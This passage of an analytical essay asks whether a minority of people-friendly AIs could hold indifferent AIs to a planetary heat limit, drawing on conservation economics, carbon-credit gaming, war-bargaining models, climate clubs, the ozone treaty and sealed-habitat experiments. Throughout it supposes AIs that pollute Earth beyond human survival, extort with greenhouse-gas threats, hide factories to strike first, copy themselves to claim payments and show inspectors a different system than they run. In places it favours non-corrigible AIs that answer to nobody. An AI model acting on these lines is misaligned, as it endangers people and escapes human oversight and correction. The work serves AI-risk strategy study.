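The plan fails for waste heat because it works only if industry depends on an input that is scarce and has an owner. Fusion fuel comes from seawater, and there is far more sunlight in space than anyone could buy. Buying up factory sites would not work either. Earth's surface is finite, but industry that releases 1,000 watts on each square metre it occupies can reach 10¹⁶ watts on 10 million square kilometres, which is 2% of that surface. Even if the friendly AIs owned the other 98%, the heat would still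 endanger people, so the AIs would have to buy a promise of restraint instead.

### A buyer in no hurry

Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, asks why rich countries haven't bought tropical forests if they value them more than loggers do. His answer is that these buyers, unlike most, don't want to use what they would buy. They only want to stop the owner from cutting the forest down, and while the trees are standing, they already get what they want without paying.

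If the owner is sure that the buyer will pay next year, it leaves the trees alone. But then the buyer sees that the forest is safe and has no reason to pay. If the owner is sure to start cutting, the buyer hurries to pay, and the owner does better by waiting for the money. Neither side can settle on a fixed plan, so in equilibrium both leave it partly to chance. In each period the buyer pays with probability *q*, and if it doesn't, the owner cuts with probability *z*. The first version of the paper, Harstad (2011), gives formulas for both. Leaving out the cost of guarding the forest, they are

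q = (1 − δ)M / (δ(P − M)) and z = (1 − δ)P / (L − δP),

where M is what the owner gains by cutting, P is the price, L is what the buyer loses if the forest goes, and δ is the value today of a dollar next period. The chance of a sale is just high enough to make the owner indifferent between cutting and waiting, and the chance of cutting is just high enough to make the buyer indifferent between paying and waiting.

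With M = 10, L = 100, δ = 0.9 and a price of 20, the buyer has an 11% chance of paying each period, and the owner has a 2.4% chance of cutting. In about 16% of cases, the forest is lost before anyone buys it. At a price of 50, the buyer is less likely to pay each period and the owner is more likely to cut, so the forest is lost in 76% of cases. An immediate sale at either price would leave the owner better off than this waiting game does, and the buyer no worse off.

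Harstad adds that the buyer is more likely to pay when cutting is more profitable. The owner therefore has a strong reason to make cutting more profitable, but no reason to make the standing forest more valuable. Renting has the same problem, since a buyer that expects the owner to wait won't pay rent either.

Harstad illustrates the waiting game with a Roman legend. A woman offered King Tarquinius nine books of prophecy at a steep price, and he laughed. She burned three and asked the same price for the remaining six. After she burned three more, the king paid the full price for the last three. In a modern case, villagers in the Solomon Islands agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon dollars. They received little of the money and killed as many as 900 dolphins.

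Ecuador tried something close to Harstad's plan for buying deposits. In 2007, President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under part of Yasuní national park if the rest of the world gave Ecuador $3.6 billion over 13 years, around half of what it expected to earn from the oil. In Mongabay's *Want to stop climate change?* (2012), Harstad said that his results had strengthened his belief in such projects. In 2013, Correa abandoned the plan, saying that only about $13 million had arrived. Ecuador started pumping the oil in 2016, and in 2023 its voters told the government to stop.

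Donors who expected Ecuador to wait would have behaved this way. But they may also have doubted that a later government would keep the promise, or not have cared enough to give $3.6 billion, so the case is only weak evidence for the model.

Friendly AIs would face the same temptation to wait. While industry is at a tenth of the heat limit, nobody is suffering, and money they don't spend on restraint could double their own factories in a year. Factories differ from trees in that their owners can shut them down again, so paying late might still save people. It would cost more, though, because the friendly AIs would be paying owners to close working factories rather than not to build them.

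Harstad notes that the model's result depends on the buyer being free not to negotiate, and that the two sides would agree at once if the buyer had to negotiate. The friendly AIs might therefore solve the problem by giving up that freedom. They could hand the payment to a system they no longer control, which would release it on fixed terms to any AI that shows restraint.

### Polluting in order to be paid

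A rancher might keep extra cattle for a while just to get a bigger payment from the farmer. Coase noticed this but thought it didn't affect the long-run outcome, because such manoeuvres come before the agreement. Experience with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, suggests he dismissed the problem too quickly.

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas called HFC-23. Under the treaty's rules, destroying a tonne of it counted as much as avoiding 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that factories could destroy the gas for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008. At those prices, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned about €270,000 more than it cost. *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a study of the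 credit scheme for developing countries, found that factories made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits for destroying it.

The clearest evidence comes from Russia. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes three projects there that destroyed the waste gases HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride. At first, two of the projects followed rules meant to stop factories from profiting by making more waste. In June 2011 they dropped the rules, retroactively from the start of 2010. Waste output immediately rose to levels the plants had never reached, mostly because they made more waste per tonne of product. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that the rate for sulphur hexafluoride at one plant rose from 2% to 16.9%. Kollmuss and colleagues cite an estimate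 that 28 to 33 million credits were unjustified, between 66% and 79% of those issued without those rules.

The plants burned the extra gas, so it did no direct harm. The climate was harmed because countries bought credits for cuts that nobody had really made, and could then emit more themselves. Friendly AIs wouldn't use their payments to justify polluting more, so they would lose only money, though a minority can't afford to lose much.

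At least one study of these schemes is less damning. Munnings, Leard and Bento compared factories that received too many credits with factories that received too few, and Carbon Pulse reports that the two errors may have cancelled out. Better supervision might have prevented the worst abuses. Yeo writes that host countries issued 97% of the credits without international oversight in the scheme that covered Russia. Auditors also disagreed about whether the Russian plants had already been burning some of their waste gas before the projects began. One firm concluded that they had, and another later concluded that they hadn't.

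The usual remedy is to measure cuts against what each polluter did before anyone mentioned payment. That is difficult in an economy that doubles every year, because a three-year-old figure would be only an eighth of what an AI would have built by now, and the AI could have inflated a more recent one. Any capable AI could also foresee that friendly AIs might one day pay for restraint, and build on Earth for that reason.

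Paying each polluter has a further weakness, because an AI can copy itself to collect more money. If each operator of a power station is paid to close it, one operator can become a hundred and claim a hundred payments. An AI could even demand payment for not building something it never wanted. The friendly AIs should cover only what an AI loses by holding back, but to do that they need to know what it would have done otherwise.

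### Could AIs keep their word?

AIs may be able to answer that question about each other better than governments can, because one AI could let another inspect its code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could help in a game where each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program, cooperates if the two are identical, and cheats if they aren't. Neither player can gain by switching to a different program, so both programs cooperate.

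Real AIs are much harder to read. A large AI system consists of billions of numbers, and inspecting them doesn't reliably reveal what the system will do. The owner could also show one system to the inspectors and run another. And many AIs would replace themselves every few months with better versions, which might have slightly different aims. An indifferent AI can promise on behalf of its successors only if it can control their aims.

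A safer method would be for the parties to build a new, simpler machine together, with each checking every part. They could give it control of the payments and of the switches on large power stations. They would then have to trust only the machine, not the other AIs' intentions. Each AI could also put down a deposit, such as a share in its asteroid mines, which it would lose if it broke the agreement. This would work as long as no AI was strong enough to seize both the machine and the deposits.

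With these methods, Ecuador could have bound its later governments, and the dolphin villagers would have had the money in escrow. But an AI that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat, so the same methods would help extortionists too.

### One treaty instead of many sales

Restraint would cost the friendly AIs far less if they paid the others all together rather than one at a time. An AI that waits alone while its rivals grow would want to be paid for its lost share of the future, but a patient AI loses almost nothing if everybody waits. If the other AIs together own nine times as much as the friendly ones, and each would lose a billionth of what it owns by waiting, the friendly AIs could cover the whole loss with nine billionths of what they own.

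The best form for the treaty is probably a fixed number of heat permits. The economist John Dales proposed in 1968 that governments sell a limited number of rights to pollute, and the United States later used tradable permits for sulphur dioxide. A cap of 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, a hundred times humanity's present energy use, would warm Earth by one to three kelvin, depending on feedbacks. With a fixed total, an AI gains nothing by splitting itself into a hundred, and a newcomer has to buy permits from an existing holder. The treaty could divide the permits according to how much industry each AI had before talks began. An outdated figure for that industry would do less damage than in a payment scheme, because it would affect who holds the permits but not the total heat.

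The friendly AIs could trade away things that they value less than Earth, such as claims to distant galaxies. A patient indifferent AI may value a galaxy far more than a few extra years of industry on Earth, so both sides would gain. But nobody has reached those galaxies, and a promise to give one up is worth little if the friendly AIs could never have held it. Impatient AIs would want something sooner, and the friendly AIs could offer them solar collectors and factories in space. The Sun gives off more than two billion times as much power as machines could use on Earth before they overheated. The new owners would also have less need to build on Earth.

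Payment should come in yearly instalments, each due only if the AI's measured heat has stayed within its permits. This is closer to renting than to buying. In Harstad's model, buying is better when the buyer values conservation highly, as friendly AIs would, but renting is better when guarding the purchase would be expensive. The cost of guarding probably matters more for a minority that couldn't defend a purchase against the majority. Each AI's payment should also depend on its own heat, not on the total. Otherwise a single AI could cancel everyone's payment by cheating, and could demand money from the other signatories in return for not cheating.

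As long as coal is the main danger, buying coal deposits is more robust than such a treaty because it doesn't need everyone's agreement. For waste heat, the treaty seems to be the best contract available, but a new AI could still wreck it by building reactors without buying permits. If the signatories pay the newcomer to stop, others will follow its example. If they don't, and its industry doubles every year, its heat output could grow from a thousandth of the cap to the whole cap in ten years, unless somebody stops it by force.

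## Could they force the other AIs to stop?

If a newcomer refuses to buy heat permits, the friendly AIs could destroy its reactors, threaten to destroy them, or stop trading with it and persuade others to do the same. If there were no treaty, they could also try any of these against the majority. Attacks work only if the attackers can trace the pollution to its source and the plants cost more to rebuild than to destroy. A threat works only if the target believes it will be attacked if it refuses and left alone if it obeys. A trade ban hurts only an AI that needs something it can't make itself or buy elsewhere.

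### Destroying the plants

Satellites could easily find the sources of heat, but gases take longer to trace. In 2018, the atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, had been rising since about 2012, although a treaty had banned its production. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the rise to eastern China, even though CFC-11 makes up only about 230 parts per trillion of the air. But this detective work took about six years, and an economy that doubled every year would grow 64-fold in that time.

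Once the friendly AIs had found the plants, they would have to destroy them faster than the others could build them. Suppose the friendly AIs own a fifth of the world's resources and spend half of their income on attacks, while the others spend all of theirs on new plants. The friendly AIs would have to destroy eight units' worth of plants for every unit they spent, just to stop the total from growing.

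A missile can easily do better than that against a single expensive target. But an industry that gives off 10¹⁶ watts would consist of ten million plants of a gigawatt each. Attackers usually need only one gap in the defence, but that wouldn't be enough here, because losing one plant in ten million would barely reduce the heat. The friendly AIs would need to hit a large part of the industry repeatedly, or find something that most of it depends on, such as a few chip factories. The damage from even a clever attack may not last. The computer worm Stuxnet probably wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them.

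In one respect, force would work better against waste heat than against carbon dioxide. Destroying a reactor immediately stops it from heating the planet, but destroying a coal plant leaves the carbon dioxide it has already emitted in the air. In either case, fires from a big war could send enough soot into the stratosphere to dim sunlight for years.

### When a threat is enough

Most disputes between armed rivals end without a war, because war destroys things that both sides want. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model of this to conflict between AIs and people. The political scientist James Fearon set out the model in 1995. Two sides, A and B, want shares of a pot of resources. If they fight, A wins the whole pot with probability *p*, but the war destroys a fraction *d* of it. War is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. A will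 accept any peaceful share *x* that beats fighting, and so will B, which means that both prefer peace when

p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

(Goldstein's wording gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is B's minimum share, not A's maximum.) The gap between the two limits is always *d*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. If A has a 20% chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of everything, A should accept any share above 16% and B should concede up to 36%.

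In the case of the air, suppose the friendly AIs have a share *s* of all resources and the same chance *s* of winning a war. They announce that they will fight unless the others hold back. Each of the others then expects to lose a fraction *d* of what it has by fighting and a fraction *c* by giving in, so it should give in whenever *c* is smaller than *d*. For patient AIs that all wait together, *c* may be less than a billionth, and almost any war would lose them more. An AI that waits alone for a month while its rivals double every year loses 5.6%, and might prefer to fight. Each AI therefore has much less to give up when the threat is against everybody at once than when it is against one of them, though threatening everybody also makes more enemies.

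A minority may be weaker in war than its wealth suggests. If the friendly AIs owned 20% of all resources but had only a 5% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of the total, the others could expect to finish with 85.5% of the original total, up from 80%. The friendly AIs would have to hand over part of their property to keep the peace and could not demand anything in return. Goldstein also excludes very unequal contests from the model, because the stronger side's losses shrink as the gap in power widens. A friendly minority with a thousandth of the world's resources could hardly make *d* large enough to matter.

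The other AIs also have to believe the threat, and they have less reason to if people have a good shelter. Suppose the friendly AIs have a 20% chance of winning, and Earth has a 50% chance of staying livable even if they do. Fighting then gives people a 10% chance of still being able to live outdoors. The friendly AIs might well fight if the alternative were certain death for everybody, but probably not if they could keep people safe in enclaves.

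### How bargaining breaks down

Goldstein mainly discusses why a bargain might fail even though both sides would gain from it. One cause is disagreement about who would win. In the example above, with a fifth of the pot at risk, suppose the friendly AIs put their chance of winning at 50% while the others put it at 20%. The friendly AIs would want at least 40% of the pot, but the others would concede at most 36%, so no split would satisfy both.

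Goldstein expects such disagreements between people and AIs because test scores are a poor guide to fighting ability, the two sides have never fought a war, and they may analyse evidence differently. Some of this would matter less between two groups of AIs, which might run on the same kinds of chip and reason in similar ways. But they would still have no past wars to learn from, and both would have reasons to bluff.

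The second cause is a shift in power. The friendly AIs can expect to grow weaker because they spend part of their income on people. Suppose the future has ten periods, each with one pot of resources, and a war now would settle who gets all ten pots. War destroys a fifth of the resources. The friendly AIs have a 30% chance of winning today but only a 5% chance from the second period on. Attacking now is therefore worth an expected 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 pots to them. If they keep the peace, the others could give them the entire first pot, but would then need to concede only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 of each of the remaining nine. That adds up to 1.36 pots, so the friendly AIs do better by attacking at once.

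A lasting promise of a quarter of every pot would have been better for both sides than war, but the stronger side has no reason to keep such a promise later. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state acting before a rival could gain strength. He also cites Fearon's finding that rational rivals may still bargain their way through a gradual shift in power. Sudden jumps in power are more dangerous. An economy that doubles in a year is somewhere between a gradual shift and a jump, and one that doubles in a month looks much more like a jump.

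Sometimes the bargain itself would shift the balance of power. In Goldstein's example, an AI that lets somebody else install an off-switch becomes weaker by agreeing, so compromise is unusually hard. Remote switches on every AI's power stations would create the same problem. A limit on growth would create a milder one, because an AI that grows less has a smaller army later. The limit would be easier to accept if everybody's shrank or grew in proportion.

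The last cause on Goldstein's list affects how bad a war gets once it has started. Two sides may both want a limited war but fail to agree on the limits. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side does better by holding back only if the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

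The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies settle on such limits by picking lines that both can recognise without discussion, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons. AIs on both sides would have factories, data centres and borders in space, so they could find some lines like these. But people most need a rule that spares civilians, and only the friendly AIs' side has civilians. The friendly AIs might instead offer a trade, such as sparing the other side's stored backups for as long as it spares cities.

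### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes something similar for present-day governments. It argues that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI capable of dominating them, because the rival might lose control of the AI, or keep control and use it, and they would find either outcome intolerable. If every state knows this, none will try to build such an AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

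They describe a ladder of responses that starts with spying, followed by hidden sabotage, such as making a rival's chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres or their power plants, and finally threats against other things the rival values. They argue that defence is difficult because nobody can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground takes three to five times as long. They recommend putting data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, so that nobody attacks an ordinary one by mistake.

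In response to the proposal, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* objects that the lines a state must not cross are unclear and hard to monitor, and doubts that the threats are credible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses how hard it is to see what a rival is doing, and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts the whole scheme. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would be inclined to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that the right measures could turn this inclination into stable deterrence.

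Policing the air would avoid the critics' first objection, because satellites can check a cap on heat, whereas nobody knows exactly which training run would produce a dominant AI. Heat also builds up gradually, so if an AI exceeds its permits by one power station, the others can shut one down. A state that fears a rival's breakthrough, by contrast, may have only one chance to prevent it.

In other ways the air would be harder to police. A secret AI project might occupy a handful of buildings rather than ten million. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't expect their standoff to last for decades, while people will need a livable Earth for centuries. Their scheme depends on a fear that all the great powers share, but indifferent AIs wouldn't fear heat as the friendly AIs do, at least until it threatened their own machines, so they would have no reason to help.

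The AIs that signed the treaty might help for a different reason, though. A hold-out that doubles every year while everyone else keeps to a cap will soon be stronger than all of them. They would want to stop it even if they cared nothing for people, just as Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to stop a rival that is pulling ahead. So force looks much more promising for holding a newcomer to an existing limit than for imposing a limit on a majority that doesn't want one. The hard part is getting the first agreement and acting while the newcomer is small.

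### The side with people to protect

The strategy-stealing assumption is that a friendly AI can mostly copy its rivals' methods and so keep its share of power. In 2019, Christiano listed ways this could fail, three of which bear directly on war.

Poison and radioactive dust kill people but not AIs, so the friendly AIs must spend part of their budget on masks, shelters and medicine, while their opponents can spend the same money on weapons. Christiano also points out that machines depend on fragile infrastructure of their own. Chip factories need extremely pure materials, and a data centre without cooling shuts down in minutes. Some weapons do more harm to machines than to people. In 1962, the United States exploded a nuclear bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, which put out streetlights some 1,400 kilometres away in Hawaii and crippled several satellites but injured nobody on the ground.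 These weapons help the friendly AIs less than they seem to, though, as long as people rely on electricity for food and water.

The second asymmetry is that an AI that doesn't care about people can make threats that a friendly AI can't copy. For example, a polluter could fill tanks with sulphur hexafluoride, a long-lived greenhouse gas, and threaten to open them unless the friendly AIs give up their asteroid mines. The friendly AIs couldn't deter it by threatening to release the gas too, because the polluter wouldn't mind.

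This threat would be harder to carry out than it sounds. By a rough calculation, matching the warming effect of a doubling of carbon dioxide would take about 180 million tonnes of the gas, which contains roughly as much fluorine as all the world's known reserves of fluorspar, the main fluorine ore. Other AIs would probably notice the factories long before they had made enough. It would be easier to threaten to destroy a sunshade that people had come to depend on. To deter this, the friendly AIs would have to threaten something the polluter values, such as its factories, and be able to carry out the threat after the shade was gone.

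The third factor is recklessness. Suppose an escalation has a one-in-ten chance of ruining Earth. If Earth matters a thousandth as much to an indifferent AI as everything else it hopes to own, that AI can expect to lose about 0.01% of what it wants by escalating. An AI that cares mostly about people on Earth can expect to lose nearly a tenth. In a standoff, the friendly AI will therefore usually back down first, and the indifferent AI knows this. Friendly AIs become more willing to escalate as the heat approaches its limit, because by then people are likely to die anyway, but this is also when the friendly AIs are likely to be weakest compared with the others.

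Law could also handicap the friendly AIs if people still own them. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a defensive AI has to obey the law, while an attacker can steal money and break into any computer. A defensive AI working as a police force could act only after a crime and only on its own state's territory, so it couldn't stop a polluter in another country that had broken no law. One working as an army could act abroad, but might start a war by doing so. The defender may, however, have more money and workers and the cooperation of the authorities. The essay considers the overall balance uncertain. It also warns that if an attacker can win in one field that is enough by itself, the defender's success in the others doesn't help. It rates biology as strongly favouring the attacker today, so friendly AIs could keep the air clean and still fail to stop a disease from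 killing everyone.

### Can good AIs stop bad ones?

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues that good artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with broadly human abilities or better, would often fail to protect the world from bad ones, even if the good ones were powerful. His reasons are that attacking is easier than defending in many fields, that people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it do what is necessary, and that it may not have the resources. He doubts that better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve this.

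That leaves options that Byrnes thinks are unlikely to be carried out well. Somebody could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. People could rely on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning that their owners can't correct them or switch them off. Or the world could build an enormous defence system after a first catastrophe. It is too late for the first option if most powerful AIs are already indifferent. The friendly minority is close to the second, particularly if its members answer to nobody and so don't need permission to act. Not needing permission would remove the problem of trust, but the minority would still be short of resources.

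Byrnes concentrates on vicious attacks by out-of-control AIs in the near future, such as setting off a nuclear war before society has strengthened its defences. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) considers such attacks less likely, because the first AGIs will probably follow their owners' instructions, and those owners will probably want to avoid an apocalypse.

This is less comforting than it sounds, because Herd reaches nearly the same conclusion by a different argument. As more groups get AIs that can improve themselves, one group may order its AI to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, and attack when ready. Whoever attacks first probably wins. Herd thinks a handful of these groups could coexist for a while, as the nuclear states have done, but not forever unless they find better ways to cooperate than people have.

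Both arguments are about an opponent that wants to win, so they apply less well to an indifferent AI that only wants to smelt aluminium. But if the friendly AIs bomb its plants or threaten to, they give it a reason to fight back and look for their weak points, and their weakest point is people. Using force may therefore turn an AI that pollutes out of indifference into the kind of enemy that Byrnes and Herd describe.

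### Could a minority lead by closing its markets?

Refusing to trade is a milder form of force that is less likely to start a war. The economist William Nordhaus worked out how it might protect the climate. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, begins with what countries do when nobody pushes them. Each country chooses how much to cut emissions, and its welfare is its output minus the cost of the cuts and its own share of the damage. If one more tonne of carbon dioxide does γ dollars of harm to the whole world, a country with a fraction θ of world output will act as if a tonne cost only θγ. Averaged over all countries, the price they act on is

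γ(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²).

With ten equal countries, this is 10% of the price that would be best for the world. With real countries, it is about 12%. Voluntary alliances hardly help, because they stay at two or three members, as in Harstad's model.

In Nordhaus's club, the members agree on a minimum price for carbon and put the same tariff on everything they import from outsiders. Using a computer model with 15 regions, he tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff and looked for clubs that no set of regions would want to join or leave.

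In one example, the carbon price is $25 a tonne, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, joining would cost it a net $8.2 billion a year. With a 4% tariff on outsiders, staying out would cost it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining would bring in $36.7 billion from the tariffs it could charge the remaining outsiders. With the tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

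This works even on a country that doesn't mind climate change. The United States' gain from joining includes $3.4 billion in reduced climate damage. An AI in the same position that didn't care about climate damage would still gain about $41 billion by joining.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | About 2% |
| $25 | 18% | About 2% |
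| $50 | 36% | About 5% for nearly the full effect |
| $100 | 72% | Not even 10% brings everyone in |

No region joins without a tariff. The most ambitious club fails because the cost of cutting emissions climbs steeply with the carbon price while the cost of the tariff stays the same, so most regions prefer to pay the tariff. When the club has few members, the tariff also applies in fewer markets, which further reduces the penalty for staying outside.

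The same problem would limit a club of AIs. In the American example, the tariff changes the balance by $52 billion, about a third of one per cent of US national income in 2011. A penalty of that relative size could persuade a patient AI to wait if all the others were waiting, but it would be far too weak to hold back an AI that stood to lose several per cent of its future by moving out of Earth alone. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and he leaves out any threshold beyond which damage becomes catastrophic. He notes that such a threshold would raise different problems, and the heat limit is one.

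A club of less than half the world can still achieve something. Iverson (2024) adds a second tier of members that must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. This gives the first tier a reason to cut more, because raising its own price also raises everyone else's. In his model, the stable first tier consists of only the United States and the European Union, which together have a little over two-fifths of world output at market exchange rates. The scheme produces four and a half times the cuts countries would make on their own. That is still only a third of the best amount, and partial cuts don't help much if they leave the heat above what people can survive.

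### The ozone treaty

Trade rules have helped to protect the air at least once. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that members banned imports of the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. Members then stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained the chemicals from non-members. A country that obeyed the limits could escape the bans even without joining. According to Brack, negotiators later disagreed about whether the rules were mainly meant to attract members or to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty.

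South Korea is the best evidence that the rules attracted members. It made 36% of the chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, much of it to countries that might soon refuse goods made with CFCs. It joined in 1992. The OECD lists other reasons countries joined, including public worry about the ozone layer and help with new technology, and says it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

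India and China held out for money. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years, but few of them joined until 1990, when the members agreed to create a fund to pay for the switch. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Once both had joined, non-members had so few trading partners left that almost every other country followed. Every country has now ratified the treaty. According to *Montreal Protocol*, an encyclopedia article, the ozone layer should recover by 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

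This is a success, but a minority did not bring it about. In the OECD's table of 20 large users, the United States, the European Community and Japan account for almost three-quarters of the CFCs and halons used in 1986. The treaty's founders were therefore a rich majority that brought in the rest. Their demands were also not very expensive to meet, because substitutes turned out cheaper than industry had expected.

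The rules also didn't cover goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. Members considered banning these goods but gave up in 1993 because inspectors often couldn't tell which ones had been made with CFCs. AIs would face the same problem, since a chip made with electricity from an illegal reactor looks like any other chip. Smuggling was also a problem. EIA (2025), a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, cites a review of 20 countries that found wide differences in how they licensed trade in the chemicals and little checking of whether the licences worked.

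The combination of payments and market exclusion is the part a friendly minority could best imitate. Suppose restraint would cost each AI 3% of its income, and being shut out of the whole world market would cost it 10%. If a club controls a fraction *m* of the market, staying outside costs 10% × *m*, so an AI should join once the club controls more than 30%. Friendly AIs with 20% of the market would need to pay AIs with slightly more than another 10% to join. After that, the rest would lose less by joining than by staying out, even without payment.

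Retaliation would ruin this plan. If the outsiders also shut out the members, an AI that joins loses access to everyone who hasn't joined, and joining pays only when

10m > 3 + 10(1 − m),

which requires *m* to be above 65%. The friendly AIs would then have to pay for another 45% of the market before anybody joined for free. Companies like those in Critch's production web, which supply each other with everything they need, could easily retaliate. A minority could avoid this only if it sold something that the others couldn't do without, such as the best chips or the only factories on the Moon that can build more factories.

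## Could people survive in protected enclaves?

Unlike the atmosphere, an enclave can be walled off, so the friendly AIs have to clean and cool only the air that people breathe, and no other AI has to agree to it. Defence again means guarding a place, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's ground war, where a defender with enough resources can cover every point. But people lose the outdoors, and most wild plants and animals die. People left outside die too, so one enclave for a thousand people is a very different outcome from enclaves for eight billion, even though humanity survives in both.

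### Air

Eight people lived in Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in the Arizona desert, from September 1991 to September 1993. It covered 1.27 hectares and contained a farm and small versions of a rainforest, a savannah, a desert, a marsh and an ocean. Its builders welded a steel liner under the soil and sealed about 80 kilometres of joints between panes of glass. Dempster (2008), in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties*, explains that sealing alone would have failed because air expands as it warms and would have leaked out or burst the glass. Two expanding chambers, called "lungs", absorbed the changes in volume. The remaining gaps were equivalent to a single hole about 19 millimetres wide, and the building exchanged less than 10% of its air with the outside each year.

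Even a seal this good only delays a long-lived poison. If a building exchanges a fraction *r* of its air each year and the outside concentration is Cₐ, the inside concentration C changes at the rate

dC/dt = r(Cₐ − C).

At 10% a year, the air inside would be half as poisonous as the air outside after about seven years. A filter can keep the level much lower because it has to clean only one building's air, rather than the whole atmosphere. If it cleans all the air *f* times a year, the inside concentration C settles at Cₐ × r/(r + f). Cleaning the air once a day would hold it to about 1/3,650 of the outside level, if the filter can bind the gas.

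Biosphere 2's worst air problem was a drop in oxygen from 20.9% of the air to 14.4% in about 16 months. The managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil turned oxygen into carbon dioxide faster than the plants could turn it back, and the bare concrete absorbed carbon dioxide, trapping the oxygen it contained. Dempster calculates that a leak of only 1% a day would have hidden the whole decline. Nelson et al. attribute such problems to scale, because a small habitat has so little air, soil and water to act as a buffer that carbon and oxygen cycle through it much faster than on Earth.

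A later Chinese experiment kept its air under much better control. Two crews of four took turns living in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory in Beijing, for 370 days. The laboratory recycled all of the crew's oxygen and water and 98.2% of the materials they needed to survive, according to *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). When the researchers cut the power for up to four hours at a time, carbon dioxide rose by 250 to 310 parts per million an hour, then returned to normal within a day. At that rate, it would have taken about a week to reach a dangerous 5% of the air.

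*Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* reports that in an earlier 105-day test in the same laboratory, 69 square metres of plants could absorb the carbon dioxide from one man and two women, but not from three men. An enclave doesn't have to rely on plants for breathable air. Submarines make oxygen by splitting water with electricity, which takes roughly 0.2 kilowatts per person.

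### Food and repair

Biosphere 2's farm had 250 square metres of land per person and supplied about 80% of the crew's food. *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* (Silverstone and Nelson, 1996), written by two crew members, reports an average diet of 2,200 kilocalories a day. The crew lost 10% to 20% of their weight, mostly in the first six months. The glass and its frame blocked more than half of the sunlight, and the weather was unusually cloudy. Mites attacked the potatoes and beans. The crew sprayed the leaves with vegetable oil to kill the mites, but the oil attracted cockroaches, which ate holes in the leaves. Farming and cooking took up 45% of the crew's time, though machines could do that work in an enclave run by friendly AIs.

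Lunar Palace grew crops on shelves under lamps. It produced 73% of the crew's food by dry weight from only 30 square metres of planted area per person.

Lamps save space but use a lot of electricity. Lovat, Noor and Milo (2025), in *Vertical farming limitations and potential demonstrated by back-of-the-envelope calculations*, find that indoor farms turn only 1–2% of their electricity into food energy. At 2%, a kilogram of dry food takes about 250 kilowatt-hours. A person who ate as much as the Biosphere 2 crew would need 0.55 kilograms a day, which would take 5.7 kilowatts around the clock. Wheat would need more, because only about half of the plant is edible. Lovat and colleagues put the efficiency limit for today's plants at around 10%, not counting the energy the lamps waste.

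Food that doesn't depend on photosynthesis can already do that well. *Power-to-food* (García Martínez, Lazouski et al., 2025) compared 12 ways of making food from carbon dioxide. Growing bacteria on hydrogen and making fats in a chemical plant each turn more than 10% of the energy supplied into food, which would cut the requirement to about 1.1 kilowatts per person. The bacteria are more nutritious than the fats. People would probably want some fresh vegetables as well, and these need little energy because they are mostly water.

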